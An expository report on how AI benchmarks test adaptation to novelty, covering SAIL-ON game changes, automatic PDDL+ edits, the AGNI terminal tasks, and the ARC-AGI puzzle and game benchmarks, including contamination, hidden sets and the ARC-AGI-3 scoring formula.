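The firewall hid the particular changes from agent-builders, but they knew a good deal about the kinds of change to expect. The public example generator could raise the number of dice from two to between three and five. Without seeing the hidden library, the Arizona State and Tufts team gave its agent code to detect added or missing dice, extra sides and loaded dice. The team also halved the value of an incomplete set for each missing property, partly because it expected that a change might alter the size of sets and this rule works for any size.

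HYDRA's developers faced a similar task. Mohan and colleagues advise modeling as many relevant aspects of the environment as is feasible, so that the model includes the parts that novelties could affect. The agent can then repair those parts by itself, but developers must first think to include them.

Under the programme's rules, the people who created the changes and the people who built the agents shared ideas. DARPA asked both groups to update the list of types of change together, and planned meetings of all the teams about every six months. In the final phase, agents had to name the type of each change in a language that both groups had agreed on. The Monopoly evaluators periodically released small sets of changes they had used, to help teams improve before being tested on the rest. DARPA had said that it preferred unpredictable generators to selection from a large list of prepared situations,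 but the Monopoly library of 50 changes was such a list, and each release left fewer changes hidden.

The Monopoly results are consistent with preparation having helped the agents. Both the leading agent and its best competitor detected attribute changes most reliably, and a developer can list a game's attributes by reading its rules. New classes of object are harder to list, and the leading agent did worst on the hard new classes. But attribute changes may just be easier to detect, since the simulator reported many of the values directly.

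Holder and colleagues consider hidden changes essential but acknowledge that they make results difficult for peer reviewers to verify. Kejriwal and Thomas add that such tests always rely to some extent on developers' good faith not to exploit accidental clues in the software.

The trials also could not show whether an agent got better at handling change in general, because under the protocol of Pinto and colleagues, evaluators reset the agent after every trial so that each trial tested the same agent. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue that a fully developed system should become better at handling adverse events by experiencing them. To measure this, evaluators would have to let an agent keep what it learned from one change and then test it on an unrelated one.

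### Generating changes automatically

In 2022, Dannenhauer and colleagues tried to choose changes without human designers. Their program makes random edits to a model of an environment written in PDDL+. There are 24 kinds of edit, such as adding an effect to an action, removing an event or changing a probability. A single edit can produce at least 42,794 versions of Termes, a domain from a planning competition, and more than 1.5 million versions of another domain, Data Network.

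Many such changes would be useless as tests, so the design keeps only those from which an agent could learn. Write V(π, σ) for the average performance of policy π in environment σ, and σ′ for the changed environment. A change has to be:

- relevant: V(π, σ) ≠ V(π, σ′) for at least one policy π
- noticeable: under some policy, the agent almost always has experiences in σ′ that it would almost never have in σ
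- controllable: some policy π′ does better in σ′ than π\*, the best policy for the original environment, so V(π′, σ′) > V(π\*, σ′)

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a change that illustrates these three conditions. An agent has to cross a grid containing lava, which at first ends the attempt with a penalty and later becomes safe to walk on. The change is relevant because policies that step on lava now do better. It is noticeable only to an agent that steps on the lava, and controllable if the lava lies on a shorter path. A cautious agent would keep avoiding the lava and never find the shortcut, so an agent may learn nothing from a change that meets all three conditions.

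Dannenhauer and colleagues tested only relevance. They generated 136 changes to Data Network, all of the same kind (added effects) out of the 24 kinds. For each change, they planned once with the original model and once with the changed model, then ran both plans in the changed environment. If the plans' costs differed, they counted the change as relevant. This is closer to a test of controllability, because it compares two ways of acting in the same changed world, but they counted differences in either direction. All 136 changes made some difference, but many made the problems easier or had little impact, and only a few made them slightly harder, so most would have given an agent little reason to adapt.

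The program chooses changes at random, but people wrote the original model and the 24 kinds of edit. Both are public, so a developer can build an agent that searches through the same edits until its model fits what it observes. HYDRA already repairs PDDL+ models in a similar way. An agent built to search those edits would have the same kind of advantage as the lever-world program.

### Changes for language-model agents

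Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a grid game with hidden rules in which the "weather" can shift during play and make actions less reliable. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, work with more practical tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands on a computer. Their system, AGNI, makes a change as follows:

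1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task several times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. The model identifies assumptions behind the successful attempts, such as that a certain folder accepts new files.
3. It alters the computer so that one assumption fails, for instance by making the folder read-only. The instructions and the marking stay the same.
4. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once by adapting.

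These checks resemble the conditions of relevance, noticeability and controllability, but AGNI applies them to each task. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on 140 pairs of tasks from the Endless Terminals set and 87 pairs from the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark.

| Model | Endless Terminals, normal | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, normal | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
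|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 6.9 |

Every model did worse after the changes, but scores on the normal tasks did not reliably predict how much worse. GPT-5.4-mini was ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the normal Endless Terminals tasks but 12 points behind on the changed ones. The comparison favours GPT-5.5 because AGNI discarded any changed task that GPT-5.5 could not solve. GPT-5.5 also devised the changes, though it was not told during the test what had changed.

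When Singh and colleagues told the models in the instructions what had changed, but not how to deal with it, the models recovered on average 72% of the performance they had lost on Endless Terminals. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what had changed. Models sometimes noticed a change without identifying its cause. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both noticed the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 55.3%, according to a judge itself based on GPT-5.5. SAIL-ON's agents had gained little from characterising changes, possibly because knowing a change's general type is less useful than knowing a specific detail, such as that a particular folder is read-only.

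Singh and colleagues also used AGNI to generate training material. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 8,000 normal tasks, and it solved 11.1% of the changed test tasks. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed ones, it solved 27.6%, with almost no loss on normal tasks. On TB-Lite, a separate set of tasks, its success rate after changes rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%. AGNI made the changes in both training and testing, so the model may have learned either how to adapt or what sort of changes AGNI makes.

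## How ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 became familiar to models

The doubt about what AGNI's training taught the model also applies to high scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Chollet published the first set of these grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), in 2019, and ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The organisers kept the scored puzzles in both sets secret. By December 2026 the best systems solved more than 90% of them, possibly in part because models had practised on many similar puzzles.

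### The puzzles and the hidden sets

Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right in at most two attempts. Grids can have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). In one public task, discussed in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), every input is a 3-by-3 grid with one grey cell in each row, and the position of the grey cell determines the colour of that row in the output. Unlike a game, such a puzzle shows everything at once and does not respond to the solver.

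People wrote the tasks by hand and gave each a different rule, so memorizing the answer to one does not help with another. Each task gives only a few examples, too few for ordinary statistical learning. The tasks assume only core knowledge, and untrained people can solve them. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and at least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 30 seconds for an average task in the first version and 300 seconds in the second.

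The other defence was to keep some tasks secret. According to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Chollet published 800 of ARC-AGI-1's 1,000 tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their makers' interfaces, which carries some risk of a leak. It reserves the private set for final scoring in contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. According to Nguyen and Trinh's *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a contest entry runs for up to twelve hours on four graphics processors, without internet access. Developers never see the private tasks, and their programs cannot send the tasks out.

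Developers did not know the hidden rules, but they knew the interface and could see from hundreds of public tasks what kinds of rules the organisers tended to use.

### Contest results from 2020 to 2026

The winner of the first Kaggle contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks. The program tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced all the example pairs. Its developer had used knowledge of the puzzles to choose the operations. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one entry, mostly by searches of this kind. Almost half of the test could thus be solved with a lot of computing and little abstraction.

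In 2024 the best score rose to 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model keeps learning during the test. The winning team, the ARChitects, first trained a language model to write grids as text. For each hidden task, their system trained the model further on that task's example pairs, generated several candidate answers, and ranked them by the probabilities the model assigned to them across several orientations of the grids. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) traces test-time training on these puzzles to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman in 2023. The method fits Chollet's idea of intelligence better than a fixed search does because the system learns something from the new task, although it had also been trained on similar tasks beforehand.

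The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and the top score dropped to 24.03%. The winner, an Nvidia team called NVARC, kept the ARChitects' general design and trained a small model on 3.26 million samples, many of them variants of computer-generated puzzles.

For the 2026 contest, ARC Prize set a target of 85% on the private set and announced that it would be the benchmark's last official Kaggle contest (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). Four teams passed the target. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, according to both Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

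*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several agents independently write and test programs for a task, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system searches for programs, as in 2020, but a language model now writes them, so nobody has to list the useful operations in advance. Nguyen and Trinh reached only 56.67% with the same open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Frieder credits the high score to many complementary choices in design and training.

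Commercial models, which do not have to fit on the contest's hardware, improved quickly too. In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself and 54% with a harness from the company Poetiq that made it check and refine its answers. Chollet and colleagues note that the harnesses of this type they had seen were domain-specific. A year later, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

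### Approaching a secret set without a leak

Developers do not need to see a private task to prepare a model for it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop that would be enough:

1. A model generates new tasks that resemble the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers, which is easy because a grid is either exactly right or wrong.
4. The developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
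5. They repeat the process, for millions of tasks if they can afford it.

Suppose that every rule is a sequence of three operations from a list of 100, which gives N = 1,000,000 equally likely rules. If developers generate M tasks at random, the expected share of rules that appear at least once is about 1 − e^(−M/N). By this rough estimate, three million tasks would cover 95% of the rules, including nearly all of those in a secret set that the developers have never seen.

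With a fourth operation in each rule, the number of possible rules, N, rises to 100 million, and the same three million tasks cover only 3% of them. This is one reason to expect the more complex tasks of ARC-AGI-2 to resist the loop for longer. However, a model that can reason does not need to have practised the exact rule. If it can work out 100 neighbouring rules from each one it has practised, three million tasks are again enough for it to reach about 95% of the rules. Better reasoning lets a model solve more tasks from the same practice, so it is hard to tell from a score how much is due to each.

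Chollet had avoided a generator, but others later built them. RE-ARC provided programs that produce unlimited new instances of the public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1. BARC had a language model write generators for new rules, starting from human examples, and NVARC did something similar on a larger scale. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) distinguishes training on such generated tasks, which encodes the benchmark's distribution in a model's weights, from general-purpose training that happens to make a model better at puzzles.

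More generated tasks do not always help, and their number is a poor guide to how much of the hidden set they cover. Nguyen and Trinh made 95,993 tasks from 12,000 rules and used them to train NVARC's model further. Training on 1,920 real tasks had raised its average semi-private score from 28.96 to 31.72, but no version trained on the generated tasks improved on that model. The generated tasks did not imitate real ones very closely. The output had the same shape as the input in 10.2% of their pairs, compared with 69.8% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. The model had also already trained on millions of samples, so it may have had little left to gain.

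### Gemini 3 and the colour numbers

A language model usually receives an ARC grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9. The colours exist only in the pictures made for people, which by convention show 3 as green and 6 as magenta. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

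A model that knew the ten colours but matched them to numbers at random would get both of these matches right one time in 90. Chollet and colleagues infer that ARC data is represented well enough in the model for it to recognise the format from the numbers alone.

The quotation is good evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material. This is unsurprising, since the public tasks have been online since 2019, along with a great deal of code and discussion. The quotation is not evidence that private tasks leaked or that Google ran the loop described above. A model could learn the colour convention from a few web pages that teach it nothing about solving the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues assert that models are now overfitting to both versions of the benchmark, but they cannot tell whether this is accidental or intentional, or how much it raises the scores.

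Researchers could give a model each task twice, the second time with unfamiliar symbols in place of the numbers, much as Świechowski and colleagues renamed the pieces in their games. A lower score on the second version would show that the familiar format had helped. But the test would not detect any advantage from having practised similar rules, because the shapes and their arrangement would stay the same.

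Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks also fails to detect practice on similar tasks, which would raise both scores and leave no gap. The comparison can still reveal memorization. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) relays Poetiq's observation that many language models do much worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones, which suggests that the models remember public tasks.

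### Better reasoning or better preparation

The rival explanation is that models became better at reasoning. The timing is the best evidence for this. Language models grew much larger during the years the public tasks were available, but they still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Scores jumped when companies trained models to reason at length before answering, and OpenAI's o3-preview passed 75% in December 2024. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models without such reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026, so exposure to ARC data cannot have been enough on its own. Reasoning systems also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Chollet and colleagues accept that these systems represent real progress.

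A model can also solve some puzzles by learning only during the test. CompressARC, a network with just 76,000 parameters, starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2's. However, its developers designed the network with these puzzles in mind.

If models had become better reasoners, they should be able to use a rule they have inferred for more than filling in one grid. Beger and colleagues tested this with PotARCin, which gives a model the usual example pairs and then sets it five further exercises, each in a new session:

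- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five pairs of grids follow the rule
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

In the task with the grey cells, the last exercise would be to look at three coloured rows and place a grey cell correctly in each.

Beger and colleagues tested five models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The models scored between 63% and 89% on the usual exercise, producing the output grid, but passed all five additional exercises on only 21–58% of the tasks. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass five exercises instead of one. A model that passed each of five unrelated exercises 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers account for this, and every model passed all five more often than such a calculation predicted.

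The change in ranking is harder to dismiss. MiniMax M2.5 solved 72.9% of the ordinary tasks and Kimi K2.5 solved 63.4%, but on all five exercises together, Kimi passed 38.6% and MiniMax 20.6%. The usual score therefore ranked the two in the wrong order for anyone who wanted a model that could use a rule in several ways.

Models also frequently wrote a correct program for a rule, then gave an answer in another exercise that contradicted the program. Beger and colleagues take this as a sign of apparent understanding without the underlying competence. The inconsistency may be less damning than that, because the model could not see its own program in the later session and had to work out the rule again. Performance also varied between identical runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five exercises on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but it did so in both runs on only 146 tasks.

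All five models had probably seen these public tasks in training. For comparison, the team wrote 50 new ones, called P-ARC. On these, every model's pass rate on all five exercises fell to between 1% and 8%, and the models wrote a correct program for only 6–25% of the tasks. Scores for ordinary output grids also fell.

Scores would drop on new tasks if familiarity had been raising them, but they would also drop if the new tasks were harder. Beger and colleagues estimate that P-ARC lies between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, but they checked only that colleagues could solve the tasks and did not formally study how hard people find them. They also generally ran the models at low reasoning effort, which would lower scores most on difficult puzzles. Some examples fit more than one rule, so a model may lose marks for a reasonable interpretation that the designer did not intend.

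PotARCin therefore weakens the claim that a high ARC score shows a firm grasp of the rules, at least for models of early 2026. It cannot determine how much of a score comes from reasoning and how much from preparation, because that would require new tasks that people find exactly as hard as the old ones. The team has also published P-ARC, so developers of later models can train on it.

### Private tasks of a different kind

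The organisers made the public and private tasks reasonably distinct, but drew both from much the same range of rules. Developers could therefore use their results on the public tasks to predict roughly how they would do on the private ones. They could also prepare a model for the private tasks by training it on enough imitations of the public ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that designers who want to test true generalization must make private sets differ in distribution from any public demonstration material. In the maze game, the hidden part must require something that practice on the public part does not teach. Hiding the particular mazes, or even new rules of a familiar kind, is not enough.

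Such a test is harder to interpret. If an agent does well on the public tasks and badly on the private ones, it may have failed to generalize, or the private tasks may just be more difficult, as with P-ARC. The designers need to measure how people do on both sets to tell the difference. Developers also lose a reliable way to check their progress before the test.

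## ARC-AGI-3: building and scoring unfamiliar games

ARC Prize tried to meet these conditions with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 short video games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. It released the benchmark in March 2026, a year after ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), human designers made every game by hand. Developers therefore have no generator to reverse-engineer. They may still learn what kinds of game these designers like to make, as entrants in the GVGAI contests could.

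### What the player sees

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. After every action, the player sees a new grid or a short animation. Nothing moves between turns, so thinking slowly is no disadvantage. The possible actions are five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell, and each game uses only some of them. ARC Prize tells players which actions a game offers, but not what the actions do, what the goal is or which object, if any, they control.

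In a public game called ls20, the player navigates a map to bring a symbol to an object it has to match. The symbol must go through several transformations on the way, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). A newcomer sees only coloured blocks and must press keys to find out which block moves and what stops it. In another public game, vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until they reach certain heights, and there is no character to move.

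*ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's technical paper, lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning. The earlier grid puzzles mainly required model-building, because they showed all the evidence at once.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a program that lists the objects in the first picture of an unfamiliar game and the geometric relations between them. On 23 public games not used to design it, the program described the geometry without error. Its guesses about the objects' purposes were right only 6–50% of the time, so an agent has to act to learn the rest.

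ARC Prize wanted the games to test reasoning and not perception, but the two are hard to separate because people see a coloured picture, while a model may receive 4,096 numbers. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in both forms. The model finished in 12 to 24 actions when given an image, compared with about ten for people, but used up its budget of 200 to 300 actions without finishing when given the numbers. Banwait ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception is not the limiting factor, because a suitable harness allowed a model to do well in some games without any change to the format. But that harness also let the model run code on earlier frames, so the model may have relied on code for some of the perception.

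### Rules for the designers

ARC Prize set up a small game studio. For each game, designers wrote a concept for the team to review, built a prototype, and tested it first on colleagues and then on the public. Most designers worked on three or four games at once. They often found it harder to think of new games than to program them.

The studio's main rules were as follows:

- A game may assume only core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, basic geometry such as symmetry and being inside or outside something, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals.
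- It may not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go".
- It must have several mechanics, meaning ways in which things in the game work. A maze that only gets bigger would break this rule.
- It must have at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught.
- A person should be able to finish it in about 20 minutes.

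The ban on symbols stops players from using familiar objects to guess the rules, as they can in many games. In a GVGAI game, a player who sees a key and a door already knows what to do. An ARC-AGI-3 game could have the same mechanic, but the key would be a plain coloured shape, and the player would have to discover that touching it opens something. For the same reason, ARC Prize publishes only a four-character code for each game and keeps its informal name secret. In Świechowski and colleagues' experiment with renamed games, familiar names helped the models somewhat, which suggests that this precaution is worthwhile.

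A game with several mechanics is harder to beat with a single discovery. If a game had only one mechanic, an agent could learn it on the first level and simply apply it from then on. When each level adds or combines rules, the agent has to keep learning, and a wrong belief from an early level can cause problems later.

### Comparing two games by their solutions

The studio also required every game to be unlike existing video games and the other games in the set. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test for this. Someone writes a separate program to solve each of two games, then looks for a single program that solves both. If the single program is at least 50% shorter than the other two combined, the games are probably too similar. This is a rough, usable version of the algorithmic complexity in Chollet's formula, since similar games should have similar solutions.

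The 50% threshold is very lenient. Let a and b be the lengths of the shortest programs for the two games, and j the length of the shortest program for both. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so j cannot be smaller than a or b. It follows that

j ≥ max(a, b) ≥ (a + b) / 2

The pair fails the test only if j ≤ (a + b) / 2, which requires a, b and j to be equal. So with the shortest possible programs, the test rejects two games only when their programs are equally long and a single program of that length solves both.

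For example, suppose that one game needs a 600-line program and that a simpler game, which uses only some of the same mechanics, needs 300 lines. The 600-line program solves both, so the second game contains nothing new to an agent that has mastered the first. The pair still passes the test, because 600 lines is only a third less than the combined 900. A threshold of 25% would catch it. The test probably catches more pairs in practice than this example suggests, because real programs are longer than they need to be and a joint program may remove some of the excess code. The studio's reviews of each concept may have caught others.

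The test also compares games with each other, not with what a developer or a model already knows. Two games can have entirely different solutions and still both resemble games from the 1980s. The designers apparently relied on their own judgement to check for such resemblances.

### Limiting success by luck

In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize released three preview games and ran a small contest scored on three hidden games. Some of the games were easy to beat by trying actions at random. The winner, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and otherwise explored mostly at random. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, kept a map of the states it had reached and avoided actions that led nowhere new. It completed 13 levels in 109,108 actions.

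For the full benchmark, ARC Prize had random agents play each game for up to a million steps and required every level after the tutorial to remain unsolved. It also used software to graph each level, with game states as nodes and actions as links. From the graph, the software can calculate or bound the probability that random play will win. The studio set a limit of 1 in 10,000. The probability for the first level of ls20 is exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the limit, but the studio tolerated some lucky wins on tutorial levels.

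A limit on random play doesn't prevent systematic search. Suppose a level requires seven correct key presses in a row, there are four keys, and any mistake sends the player back to the start. Random play succeeds once in 4⁷ = 16,384 attempts, so the level passes the limit. But a program that records its mistakes tries at most three wrong keys at each step, so it finishes within 91 actions without understanding the level. A person who sees the path may need seven or eight. The examiner has to count actions to tell these two players apart.

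### Public and private games

ARC Prize divided the games into three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstration |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models through their makers' interfaces |
| Fully private | 55 | Scoring the contest |

ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The public games, which contain 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026), are deliberately easier and more fun. The private games use a wider range of mechanics, which overlap little with those in the public games, and require players to combine them in more complicated ways.

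This difference is meant to make practice on imitations of the public games less useful than similar practice was for ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 withholds many of the game mechanics, so both the individual games and the family they belong to are less familiar. Developers still know a lot about the hidden games, including the interface, the list of core knowledge, the level structure and the scoring rules.

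An agent may score lower on the private games only because they are harder. ARC Prize can check this better than most designers, since it tested people on both the public and private games and compares an agent with people on each level. Outsiders cannot check it in the same way, because ARC Prize has released step-by-step records of human play only for the public games.

The semi-private games carry the same risk of leaking as the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, because ARC Prize has to send every frame of a game to the model developer's servers each time it tests a new model. The fully private set goes only to very few partners.

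### Testing the games on people

The human study took place at a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, though ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants. The participants were members of the public with no special training, and each received $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. They got no instructions for the games and could play each one only once. Staff asked them to stop an attempt after 20 minutes and ended it after 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

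Ten people played each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them independently completed every level. The 414 candidates averaged seven attempts each, so the studio presumably dropped or revised some games before ten people had played them. Requiring two human solutions makes a score of zero easier to interpret than it is in a randomly generated world, because those solutions show that a player can discover the rules from the screen.

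Finding at least two solvers in a panel of ten does not show that most people can solve a game. If only one person in ten could solve it, a panel of that size would still have a 26% chance of including at least two solvers. The studio could also revise a game that failed and test it again. Some games in the final set may therefore be too hard for most players.

ARC Prize published results for each public game, including these:

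| Game | People who played | People who completed every level |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| ft09 | 10 | 4 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 |

Players completely solved the game in 42% of plays across the 25 games. The figure for the private games is probably lower, since they are harder for people too. Some failures don't reflect a game's overall difficulty. In cd82, two of the eleven players never got past the second level, but most of the others finished the game.

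### From actions to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. It counts only actions that affect the game, not thinking, running code or other internal work. For each level, ARC Prize sets the human baseline at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with four people the baseline is the third-lowest count.

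Let h be the baseline and a the number of actions the agent took. *ARC-AGI-3* prints the score for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

An uncompleted level scores zero. The score for a game with n levels, of which the agent completed the first k, is

E = min [ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

Each level is weighted by its number, so the last level of a five-level game counts five times as much as the tutorial. The first term caps the score for each game, so an agent that completes only the first four of five levels cannot score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it played them. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games.

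Suppose an agent plays a five-level game. It matches the human baseline on level 1, has half the human efficiency on level 2 and a quarter on level 3, and never completes level 4.

| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 120 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
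| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.6875, and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 11.25%. The ceiling for three levels is 6/15, or 40%, so it doesn't affect this score. The paper's examples also use five levels, although its design rules require at least six. In a six-level game, the same play would score 8.0%.

The printed formula applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which allows a level score of up to 1.3225, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. This is probably a slip, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also limits the level score to 1.15, and Banwait writes the formula with the limit outside the square, as min(1.15, (h / a)²). The difference affects only agents that beat the human baseline on at least one level. With the limit applied after squaring, an agent with the maximum score on the first four of five levels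 could take 20% more actions than people on the last level and still get 100% for the game, compared with 68% more under the printed formula.

ARC Prize changed the scoring on 14 April 2026, three weeks after the launch (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). The baseline went from the second-best person on each level to the median, and the limit rose above 100%. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could leave a player unable to match the best runs. Under the old limit, a player could also easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still finish below 100%. Such cases now lower scores less. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

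### Squaring the penalty

If the score were a plain ratio of human actions to agent actions, an agent that took twice as many actions as people would score a half. ARC Prize considered this too generous to agents that succeed by trying everything, so it squares the ratio, which lowers the score to a quarter.

Squaring can also give an agent that finishes a game a lower score than one that gets stuck early. Suppose agent P completes all five levels at 40% of human efficiency, while agent Q matches people on the first two levels and goes no further. P scores 0.4² = 16%, and Q scores 3/15 = 20%. Without squaring, P would score 40% and Q would still score 20%. Someone who wants to know which agent can work out an unfamiliar game would probably choose P.

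Models also had no explicit reason to save actions. The standard instructions tell them that they are playing a game and that the goal is to win, but don't mention that actions count toward the score. People received the same information, but they were paid for each game they solved and had limited time, which may have encouraged them to move on quickly.

In official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, because a full run of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since an agent that slow would earn less than 4% for the level anyway. But the agent also loses the chance to play the later levels, which greatly lowers its score if it is slow to understand a game but would play well afterwards. For example, an agent that takes six times as many actions as people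 on level 2 of a five-level game, and matches them on the other four levels, would score 87% if allowed to continue but only 6.7% if stopped at level 2.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, reported that leading models generally play a game about as efficiently as people once they understand it. If so, squaring makes little difference to their scores on completed levels, and most of the remaining variation comes from which levels they complete.

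### A baseline made of people who succeeded

The baseline for a level leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. On an early level, nearly everybody succeeds, so the middle finisher is fairly typical of all players. On the last level of bp35, only two of 14 players succeeded, and the baseline comes from the slower of the two. Later levels count for more and usually have fewer finishers, so an agent is usually compared with a more select group of players on the levels worth more points.

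An ordinary median over all players would not solve this, because in many games more than half never finished. ARC Prize could instead report each participant's score under the formula it applies to agents. The published results allow a rough check for ft09, a six-level game with ten players. Four people completed every level, and the others completed 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 levels. Even if all ten had been perfectly efficient, the ceilings would have limited their average score to 46%.

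ARC Prize's launch announcement nevertheless put the human score at 100% and frontier AI's at 0.26%. The human figure meant that at least two people had solved each game, while the AI figure was an efficiency score. The Decoder pointed out at the time that the two were not on the same scale. *momom2's shortform*, an online critique, goes further and calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get the result it wanted. That is too strong a criticism of the two-solver rule, which ARC Prize stated openly and which serves a good purpose. It is a fairer criticism of the headline, because a benchmark that keeps only games people have solved will always be 100% solvable by people, whatever their advantage over AI.

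The selection also favours people in another way. The studio discarded or revised games that people found too hard, including any that an AI system might have found easy, but it did not discard games that people found easy and AI systems found hard. The size of the gap in March 2026 therefore partly reflects this selection. Selection alone does not explain a gap between 0.26% and even a modest human average, but it makes the exact size hard to interpret.

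momom2 also objects that the benchmark cannot measure performance above the human level. A high level score can make up for a weak one, but no game score can exceed 100%. This limitation became practical during 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, as Faisal reports. The raw action counts still distinguish agents at that level. The earlier GPT-6 Astra, for example, had used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average.

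### What designers and developers have in common

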